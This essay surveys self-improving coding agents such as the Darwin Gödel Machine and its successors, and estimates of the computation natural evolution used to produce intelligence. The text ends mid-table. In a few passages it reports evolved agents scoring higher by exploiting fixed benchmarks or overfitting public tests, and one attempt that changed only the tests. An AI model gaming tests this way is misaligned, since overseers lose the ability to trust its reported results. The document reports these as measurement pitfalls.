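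The SWE-bench run lasted 80 iterations, run two at a time, and each produced one new agent. It took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, comparable to the best human-designed, open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked. Some commercial agents still scored higher.

The Polyglot run used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. On the sample of 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but on the whole benchmark it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When a search selects the best of many agents by their scores on a small sample, some of the winner's lead is usually due to luck.

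A programmer would recognise most of the changes as sensible. The evolved agents could view a few lines of a file and replace a single passage. They made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best result. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and the route to EQU in Avida included similar drops.

The SWE-bench scores may be unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because it found flawed tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. Any search that optimizes agents for a fixed test can also raise their scores by exploiting the test, without making them better at the work.

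### Removing the archive or the self-editing

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-editing: the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

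Without the archive, the search achieved almost nothing, because one bad edit handicapped all the agents that came after it. This fits the earlier results on stepping stones. In another version, the original agent made every change, so the editor never improved, but this version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better changes to itself, therefore accounts for at most the remaining 11 points.

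There is some direct evidence that the agents became better at editing code. About 51 per cent of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made the changes. But the full system's run cost more than twice as much as either of the first two stripped-down runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar results, with a mean of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3. They report no repeat runs for SWE-bench.

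The rule of always editing the best agent comes from the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another system from 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA makes its best agent so far the editor. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) says SICA's makers reported an increase from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. A search without branching can therefore also improve an agent substantially, at least when the tests give quick and clear feedback.

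### Better ways to choose parents and use failures

The successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine keep its basic loop but change either how it selects parents or what information the editing agent receives.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's own score was only weakly related to how well its descendants did. Its system therefore rates an agent by the combined success rate of that agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 12 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 23 of 40. A has the higher individual score, but its combined rate is 18 of 50 (36 per cent) and B's is 27 of 50 (54 per cent), so the system is more likely to create new agents from B. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a child agent that keeps failing.

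The family's success rate is meant to estimate how good the best agent in that family will be by the end of the run. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with the exact value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that every self-edit uses the same amount of resources. The real system has only the estimate, which is bound to be rough early in a run, when families are small.

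The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.67 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.33 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50 per cent for SICA. It also used 2.38 times less processor time than one of these rivals. Its lead in score amounts to two to four tasks, so the reduction in processor time is more impressive.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let separate branches of the family tree learn from one another. Their system picks two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and that solve different tasks from their nearest neighbours. Each parent then sees the code changes and failure logs of both before it edits itself. With the same number of agents, the system scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench, while their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

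The comparison is fair because both systems used the same models. The overall increase from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent is harder to interpret, because Weng and colleagues saved money by using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the SWE-bench run before switching to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that the search sped up later because useful discoveries had built up in the archive, but the change of model may explain much of the speed-up.

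*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on diagnosing why an agent fails. A single failed task leaves the editor with many possible causes. Suppose an agent fails one task that depends on its file search, editing tool and time limit, and another that depends only on its editing tool and memory. The editing tool is then the most likely cause. The system therefore has three kinds of self-edit. One uses a single failure, as before, another compares the same agent's attempts at different tasks, and the third compares attempts at the same task by agents from different branches.

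Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely, but only in a simplified model where each task requires a fixed set of features and the comparisons are not misleading. In practice, their agent's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model.

The most recent of these systems is Population-Centered Evolution, introduced in *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that in one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the agents together solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best single agent did, so useful abilities had stayed scattered across the population. Population-Centered Evolution gathers every agent's attempts at a task and gives the editor a short summary of what tends to go wrong.

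Of 17 attempts at one task, six solved it, ten submitted no code change, and one changed only the tests. Earlier edits had allowed more retries, but this had not reliably helped. The summary pointed the editor to the code that determines when an attempt ends, and the editor found that an attempt could end without any check that a change existed. The child added this check and allowed a limited number of repair attempts.

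Yan and colleagues compared the two methods using the same models, starting agent and number of generations. Their method scored 72.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 96.7 per cent on Polyglot, 3.2 and 5.9 points higher than Group-Evolving Agents, and used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). They ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot, and their worst run scored higher during the search than the other method's best. This is the best-controlled comparison of the four, but it is still small.

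The headline scores on SWE-bench Verified look like steady progress, but each comes from a different setting:

| System | Model that did the tasks | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 200 | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5-mini | 60 | 56.7% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | whole benchmark | 71.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 78.3% |
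| Population-Centered Evolution | DeepSeek Flash | 200 | 72.1% |

Both the models and the search methods improved between 2025 and 2026. Only comparisons within each experiment can separate their effects, and these show gains of a few points to about 15.

### AlphaEvolve and search towards a set objective

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop for a different purpose. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. Language models then propose changes to earlier versions kept in an archive, and an evaluator scores each new version.

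Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and faster code that cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1 per cent.

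These results are more convincing than a benchmark score because they are useful in themselves, and other people can check a multiplication method. They are not evidence of open-ended search, since a person chose the objective of each search. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) separates changes to an agent from changes to the program it is working on, and puts AlphaEvolve's search in the second group. A better matrix multiplication method doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next algorithm. The faster training of Gemini is a partial exception, because a model that trains faster could help later searches, but a 1 per cent saving in training time is a very weak form of self-improvement.

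### What the edits contain

A rising score does not show whether a search is finding new ideas or adjusting old ones. To find out which was happening, Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten from programming contests, used five language models, and lasted 100 iterations each. Another language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels mostly agreed with those of people who checked a sample.

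The most common type of edit changed numerical settings, but the edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added an outside software library, 1.61 times for those that made the program more efficient, and 1.55 times for those that changed its basic structure. The 3.58 figure is the least reliable because it rests on only 104 edits, and this was the only type on which the model and the human checkers did not agree well.

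Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress in the mathematical runs came only from tuning numbers. They took programs from the middle of the runs and gave a standard optimiser 24 tries at improving the numbers without changing the programs' structure. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole evolutionary run. In one geometry problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886. Evolution found useful structures early, but much of the remaining search went into tuning numbers, which the optimiser does better with less compute.

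About 30 per cent of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines that the same branch had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the searches were running out of new things to try, although restoring a deleted line can be a sensible way to undo a mistake.

The lines of descent were short, with a typical winning program six steps from the starting program in the mathematical problems and four in the contest problems. Most of the search went into branches that did not lead to a winning program. In Avida, the routes to EQU took at least 51 steps. The step counts are not directly comparable, because a single edit by a language model can do far more than a mutation in Avida. Still, reaching a solution in a few large jumps is more like a programmer's trying several known approaches than like building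 up a long series of discoveries.

On the contest problems, a higher score did not always mean a better program. When Pelleriti and colleagues checked the improvements against the contests' private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems examined.

No agent edited its own scaffold in these runs, so the findings may not fully apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors. But they fit Byrnes's expectation that automated search would mostly adjust designs people already had.

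### A changing program around a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its four successors evolve the instructions, tools and procedures around a language model, but never change the model itself. These can help the model use abilities it already has, but they do not give it new ones as training can. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system.

In one test by Zhang and colleagues, changing the language model improved the agent's score slightly more than evolving its code did. The original agent scored 14.2 per cent on Polyglot with o3-mini, and 80 iterations of evolution raised this to 30.7 per cent. The unevolved agent scored 32.0 per cent when they switched the model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

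On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The improvements also transferred to o3-mini, whose score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot, however, hardly helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of just over one point are weak support for that claim.

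Agents evolved on one benchmark also beat the original agent on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20.0 per cent. The improvements therefore transfer between kinds of programming task, but unevenly, and they provide little evidence about work other than programming.

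Nobody has shown that the gains continue. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer run would keep improving, and Yan and colleagues stopped after ten generations. A score of 96.7 per cent on Polyglot also leaves almost no room for improvement on that benchmark. When an agent reaches the top of a fixed benchmark, selection stops favouring changes, as it did for Fogel's predictor once it had mastered its sequence.

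POET avoided this for a while by producing new obstacle courses as its walkers improved. The coding agents, by contrast, work only on tasks that people chose in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stay fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit their own editing procedures, and calls them "fully open-ended". That seems too strong, because a search that can rewrite its own methods still needs new problems to keep finding new things.

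These systems also provide little evidence of evolved learning code. An evolved agent that looks at its earlier attempts before trying again learns a little within a task, but its ability to use those attempts comes mostly from the language model, which had it before the search began. The search has found a better way to use a learner that people trained. There is stronger evidence that evolution can improve the process that makes new agents, since the evolved agents produced more working children than the original one did.

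Some researchers do let experience change the model. Ren and colleagues treat this as a separate path to self-improvement, slower than changing the scaffold but more lasting. Zhou and colleagues mention Tool-R0, in which one part generates tasks, another learns to solve them with tools, and both improve through reinforcement learning. This is closer to POET and avoids the limit of a fixed model. However, people supply the training method, so the outer search does not have to discover how to learn.

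### Organisations pursuing self-improving agents

At least two companies are pursuing this general route. Recursive Superintelligence is working on AI that improves itself, and Sakana AI, in Tokyo, has a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Three of the five researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine had posts at Sakana, so the company already has a technical result to build on. One of them, Robert Lange, later developed ShinkaEvolve with two others. This program-search system tries to use fewer trials by rejecting proposals too similar to earlier ones and by choosing which language model should write each edit. It was one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied. On one contest problem, its public score rose while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points.

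For future work, the Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes evolving the tasks along with the agents and letting the system change how it runs its own archive. It also suggests that an agent could rewrite the script that trains its language model, which would remove the limit of a fixed model.

That last step would make every trial much more expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with the model already trained. If each child also needed a newly trained language model, the same budget would cover far fewer children, and each would take much longer to produce. The search would then face the shortage of information that Byrnes described. Using smaller models would reduce the cost, but the search would have to find changes that still helped when applied to a large model.

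## How much computation natural evolution used

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine could improve a coding agent for $22,000 because people had already paid to train the language model it used. A search that started from simple parts would have no trained model to build on. Natural evolution is the only such search that has produced general intelligence, so an estimate of how much computation it used would give a rough idea of how much computation it might take to repeat.

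The best-known estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such software with the methods of 2020, using six comparisons with biology. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans.

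### From worms to 10⁴¹ operations

Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation in full. It multiplies the number of animals alive at any moment by the computation each one does per second and by the number of seconds since neurons appeared:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The time is the easiest of the three to defend. Almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex organisms, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. She also mentions roughly a billion years in the same passage, but a factor of two or three hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

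Cotra bases her estimate of the number of animals on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Estimates of how many are alive today range from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she uses the middle value. She assumes that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed about the same throughout, although the earliest animals must have taken some time to become so numerous.

Estimates of the computation behind the evolution of human intelligence depend largely on small animals such as nematodes, because they did most of the computing for almost all of evolutionary history. Cotra puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so seven billion people perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as all nematodes. But before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who together would have performed less than 10²² FLOP/s.

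The computation per animal is the least reliable of the three numbers. A budget of 10,000 FLOP/s for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, allows about 33 operations per neuron per second. The right figure depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. If evolution depended on that much detail, a worm would need 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s and the total would rise to about 4 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

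### Counting neurons instead of animals

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate eight years earlier, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They counted neurons rather than organisms for two reasons. First, bacteria and similar single cells are by far the most numerous organisms, with 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ alive today, and much of their evolution went into problems that engineers can skip. For example, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. Second, scoring candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary search, and to score a candidate for intelligence, a program would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it developed and learned.

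The estimate starts with 10¹⁹ insects and assumes each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, gives 10²⁵.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron varies far more. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Models more detailed than Hodgkin-Huxley take a thousand to ten thousand times as much as Hodgkin-Huxley does, while models that treat groups of neurons as units might take a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the very simple model. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total.

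The lower figure seems to be a mistake. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years at one FLOP/s per neuron, their least demanding case, would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10³⁴ FLOP/s if the replay lasted a year. With that correction, Cotra's estimate is just below the bottom of their range.

With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, 3,000 times Cotra's total of 10⁴¹. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons, about 30 times as much computation per neuron, and a simulation three times as long. None of these choices is unreasonable, so Cotra's total is a fairly low value among many defensible ones.

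### How far away that is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, had published no estimate above about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a single training run by September 2025. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the biggest run grew fivefold every year, it would close the gap in about 20 years:

years = log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log(5) = 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20

If better methods also cut the computation needed for the same job by two-thirds each year, effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year, and the gap would close in about 12 years. Developers have probably trained larger models since that estimate, but if the biggest run is already five times the size, the wait is only one year shorter.

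Neither number is a forecast, because fivefold annual growth cannot go on for that long at anything like today's prices. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a critique by the blogger meanderingmoose, Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which means that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much each year. Spending would have to grow almost fourfold a year to supply the rest of the fivefold increase. A run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost more than the world's annual output within nine years.

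Cotra capped spending on a single project at 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $200 billion. Raising spending from $1 billion to that cap would buy 200 times as much computation, but the project would still need 10¹² times more. Falling computing prices alone would take about a century to close that gap, and Cotra expected prices to stop falling after a millionfold drop.

The threefold gain in efficiency is just as doubtful here. It describes how much less computation engineers need each year to train a neural network to a given standard, and it comes from better network designs, data and methods of gradient descent. Few of these would help a program that evolves creatures through mutation and selection. Evolutionary search has its own improvements, such as novelty search and the stricter transfer test in POET, but nobody has measured a steady yearly rate for them. Cotra assumed a slower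 rate for the evolution anchor, with the computation required halving every two or three years and never falling below a hundred-thousandth of its 2020 level.

Faster growth also makes the uncertainty in the anchor matter less. If computation grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in less than a year and a half, so an error of six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) would shift the date by under nine years. If only falling prices drove growth, the same error would shift it by half a century.

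### The cost of a world

Sempere objects that Cotra counts the computation in animals' neurons but not in their environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution would have to compute the animal's surroundings too. AlphaGo's designers, for instance, had to simulate the Go board as well as the player. Sempere does not know how much computation Cotra's estimate leaves out, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

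He gives two examples of what a world might cost to run. The video game Minecraft needs a home computer capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a supercomputer built to model the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Even the second, running for all 10¹⁶ seconds, would add only 6 × 10³² FLOP, which is nothing beside 10⁴¹. But one Minecraft world surrounds a handful of players, and the anchor has 10²¹ animals in it. The result depends on how many such computers the world needs:

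| Simulated surroundings | FLOP/s | Total over 10¹⁶ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One atmospheric supercomputer | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10³² |
| A Minecraft computer for every 10 × 10 metres of the Earth's surface | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A Minecraft computer for every animal | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| One operation per second for every relevant atom | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |

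If the animals can share a world divided up by area, simulating the environment takes about a quarter as much computation as simulating the neurons, and the anchor barely changes. But each square would then hold around 200 million worms, leaving 2,500 FLOP/s per worm to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. If every animal needs surroundings as detailed as a Minecraft player's, the anchor is too low by more than seven orders of magnitude.

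The atom-based estimate in the bottom row comes from a post by meanderingmoose, who argues that neurons deserve no special place in the calculation. Evolution changes DNA, and selection acts on it through the heart, the gut and the weather as much as through the brain. The post allows 10²⁸ atoms for each of 10¹⁰ people and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. It gives the total as 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but its factors multiply to 10⁶⁰. Replaying evolution on that scale would be infeasible. Meanderingmoose sees little reason to expect AI developers to need such a replay, since they already have human brains to learn from.

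Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better, and point out that AI programs often develop in simple games or worlds made of mathematical symbols. A good test might also measure a creature's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its whole life. They reject using the real world as the environment by giving the creatures robot bodies, because evolution in real time might take millions of years.

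The reply is persuasive that a simulation need not track every atom, since nobody has suggested how each atom's position could matter to the evolution of reasoning. It is less persuasive about simple games, because Tierra, Avida and POET all ran in worlds that took little computation to simulate, and many researchers blame those worlds for such systems running out of novelty.

Nobody has found a good way to settle how rich the world must be. For *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that might produce intelligent life, then gave up. They found that a smaller world would also need a smaller population, which would have left them guessing what some other process might do instead of estimating what evolution did.

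Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, suggested a sensible scale for judging the answers, based on how much computation the environment needs compared with the neurons. An extra 10 per cent would be negligible, an equal amount would be a concern, ten times as much would mean Cotra made a mistake, and 10¹⁰ times as much would be a disaster for the estimate. The table includes all four outcomes.

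### Energy, luck and other corrections

Ahuja and Schmidt then collected other people's corrections to the anchor. Jennifer Lin, one of these critics, adds that a replay would also need a space of possible brains as rich as the one evolution searched, and bodies to connect those brains to the world. She does not expect the simulation technology to cause delays, but thinks the environment could take a significant share of the total computation. She does not quantify any of this.

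Ege Erdil started from energy, which let him avoid the question of what to simulate. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so the sunlight that has reached the Earth limits how much computation could have happened here. He got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt objected that living things are far less efficient than the physical limit allows. They replaced it with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and with that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They present the last figure as a better upper bound than Cotra's.

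Those two results look too low for the method. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, all the sunlight that reached the Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds would have powered nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so the lower figures must leave out almost all of the energy. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and it gives little reason to prefer 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴¹.

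Apart from counting atoms, the largest correction they list is for the chance that Earth was unusually lucky. Erdil thinks this could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷.

### Evolution's wasted effort

None of these corrections account for how poorly suited natural selection was to producing intelligence. It selected for surviving offspring, and a more intelligent animal often needs more food and a longer childhood to support and develop its brain. Shulman and Bostrom add that in very dangerous surroundings, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of evolution was unrelated to intelligence, such as the continual competition between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and cannot use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one.

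Selection was slow as well. The anchor includes every second of every animal's life, but selection depends on little more than how many offspring the animal left. By Cotra's figure, a human brain performs nearly 10²⁴ FLOP in 25 years, a typical generation. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cover about 600 such lives. An engineer who wanted cleverer creatures could test them early and often, on problems that became harder in small steps.

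Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they could find no basis for saying whether that means 5, 10 or 25. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring the top of their range down to about 10²⁶ FLOP, less than developers have already used on a single model. It cannot apply to every estimate, though, because if it applied to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, the home computer in the Minecraft example could evolve a general intelligence in under six hours. Reductions of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's estimate down to 10³⁶ or 10³¹ FLOP, and the experiments so far do not show which is closer.

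### An upper bound and a best guess

People use 10⁴¹ FLOP both as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop general intelligence and as an estimate of it, but the figure works much better as an upper bound. Cotra herself gave only 10 per cent weight to the hypothesis that training would need as much computation as evolution did, which would be true if human methods were about as efficient as natural selection. Her central estimates from scaling up neural networks ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

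Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the evolution analysis very conservative because machine learning can make much faster progress than the trial and error of natural selection. Shulman similarly argues that if intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the difficulty for engineers should be well below the evolutionary bound. These arguments lower the estimate for AI in general more than for an evolutionary search, which would keep some of the trial and error. A replay of evolution in a simulated world would keep nearly all of it, while an outer search that used gradients, as DiscoRL did, would keep very little.

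Evolving general intelligence could take more than 10⁴¹, even though that figure is meant as an upper bound, because it estimates only what neurons did in a single history that succeeded. A second attempt with the same computation might fail through bad luck, or because its designers had left something important out of the world. Sempere used to find the bound especially convincing because he thought that literally rerunning evolution would have a good chance of producing something as intelligent as a human. He still thinks so, but he now thinks a rerun could require far more than 10⁴¹. He advises readers to change their expectations about AI only slightly because of this, unless they had relied mainly on the evolution anchor.

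Cotra's whole set of comparisons led her to a forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says no longer seems plausible. The progress since 2020 came from training large networks, so it is not evidence that evolution used less computation than she thought.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo reversed the question in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, where "OOMs" are orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built by the end of 2020, using only the ideas of the time, if all computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match. A project like GPT-3, which used about 10²³ FLOP, could then have used 10³⁵.

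One of his five answers, "Crystal Nights", is a replay of evolution. Researchers would build a planet-sized virtual world with fairly realistic physics and fill it with primitive creatures, whose bodies and minds would grow from a shared library of code. The creatures would exchange pieces of this code when they reproduced. The world could run for a billion simulated years if necessary.

By Cotra's estimate this would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the researchers would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo thinks that may be possible, and suggests several ways to save:

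- Start with large-brained land animals instead of worms.
- Make big brains cheap to run, let creatures come back to life a few times, and let parents pass on what their brains have learned.
- Raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck or starts a pointless contest over the size of its antlers.
- Scatter machines around the world that give out food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

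He compares the last idea to dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than natural selection would have. He gives a number only for the first saving, one or two orders of magnitude, so the others would together have to supply at least a further factor of 10,000. Selective breeding certainly speeds up evolution, but Benson-Tilsen's point that breeders start with stock evolution has already refined applies here too. Kokotajlo also notes that he is a philosopher, not an evolutionary biologist.

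Three of his other projects also use evolutionary search. In one, researchers take a language model far larger than GPT-3, build 50,000 different organisations out of copies of it, let each work for 100 million steps, and breed from the best for 50,000 generations. This is a vastly larger version of evolving a program around a fixed model. In "Skunkworks", a program generates 1,000 variations of an engineering design, tests them in very detailed simulations, and repeats the process for 1,000 generations. In "Neuromorph", researchers scan a human brain, fill in the unknown details at random, and search through 100,000 generations of 100,000 variants, each running for a simulated year.

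Kokotajlo estimated a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the five projects in this imaginary world would lead to transformative AI. He estimated Cotra's answer from her chart at about 50 per cent. Because his own figure covers all five projects, it is weak evidence about whether the replay of evolution would work without the others. It is also a judgment about a situation that nobody can test.

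In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed a testable version of Neuromorph. Simulating 100 generations of 100 *C. elegans* worms, with each worm's neurons run for a day using the Hodgkin-Huxley model, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which he estimated would cost $3. So he asked why nobody seemed to have produced a working simulated worm.

Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate than people, neuron for neuron, because a worm's genome, unlike a human's, has room to specify each neuron separately. Shah thought this possible, but noted that even a hundredfold difference would only raise the price to $300. He expected the real obstacle to be the many details the plan leaves open, such as how the neurons connect to one another and to the senses. Guessing each detail would produce gibberish, and searching through all the combinations would soon exhaust the available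 computation. A simulated planet has many more such details than a worm, so much of the 10³⁵ FLOP might be used to find conditions in which anything interesting evolves.

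## How many steps evolution needs, and which must come in order

Even with 10⁴¹ FLOP of compute, a project could not count on replaying evolution within a few years. Generations must run one after another, however many machines are used, because no creature can have grandchildren before it has children.

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life, or about 320 million years. To replay that in three years, a simulation would have to run about 10⁸ times faster than real time.

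A nerve cell takes roughly a thousandth of a second to fire. At 10⁸ times normal speed, the simulation would have 10 picoseconds to compute each firing, while a 3 GHz processor needs about 330 picoseconds for one clock cycle. No number of such processors could reproduce all of this nerve activity in three years, so the replay would have to skip most of the time that animals lived through.

Skipping is easier if only the number of generations matters. At one generation a year, 320 million years of evolution is 320 million generations, and fitting them into three years leaves about 0.3 seconds for each. The enhanced version of POET took about 17 seconds per iteration, so 320 million iterations would take about 170 years. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 40 rounds of two agents each in two weeks, and at that rate 320 million rounds would take about 300,000 years. Either system might need fewer.

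### Ways to save serial time

Benson-Tilsen doubts that a big artificial evolution will find general intelligence soon, partly because of the serial time it would need, meaning time for steps that must happen one after another. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he accepts that there are probably many clever ways to shorten the process, but says that finding them would itself be significant conceptual progress. He thinks research also takes serial time, because many insights depend on earlier ones and adding researchers can barely speed up a sequence.

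One way to save time is to shorten the generations. Animals spend much of their lives growing, sleeping and looking for food, whereas a program can start its test at once. Copies of one learner can also gather experience on many machines and pool it. This works best early in a search, when the tests are simple. As Byrnes objected, later trials may each take weeks or months.

Better guesses also save time, since one edit by a language model can replace many mutations. But a language model can take such large steps because people have already written similar code, and there is no comparable stock of code for a generally intelligent learner.

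A search that starts from a trained model skips the steps that produced the model's abilities. This could save more time than anything else, but only if the remaining steps build on those abilities. If general intelligence needs a different kind of learner, the search may have to undo some of what the model learned. All these savings make 320 million generations a poor forecast for anything except a literal replay of evolution. Nobody has a good replacement for that figure, because the number of steps depends on the problem.

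### The same string under three kinds of reward

Suppose a search has to find one particular string of 100 bits. It starts with a random string and makes a copy in which each bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping. If the copy scores at least as well as the original, the search keeps it, and otherwise it keeps the original. The expected number of trials depends on what earns a reward:

| What earns a reward | Expected trials |
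|---|---|
| Every correct bit | about 1,100 |
| Correct bits from the left, up to the first mistake | about 8,600 |
| Only the complete string | of the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰ |

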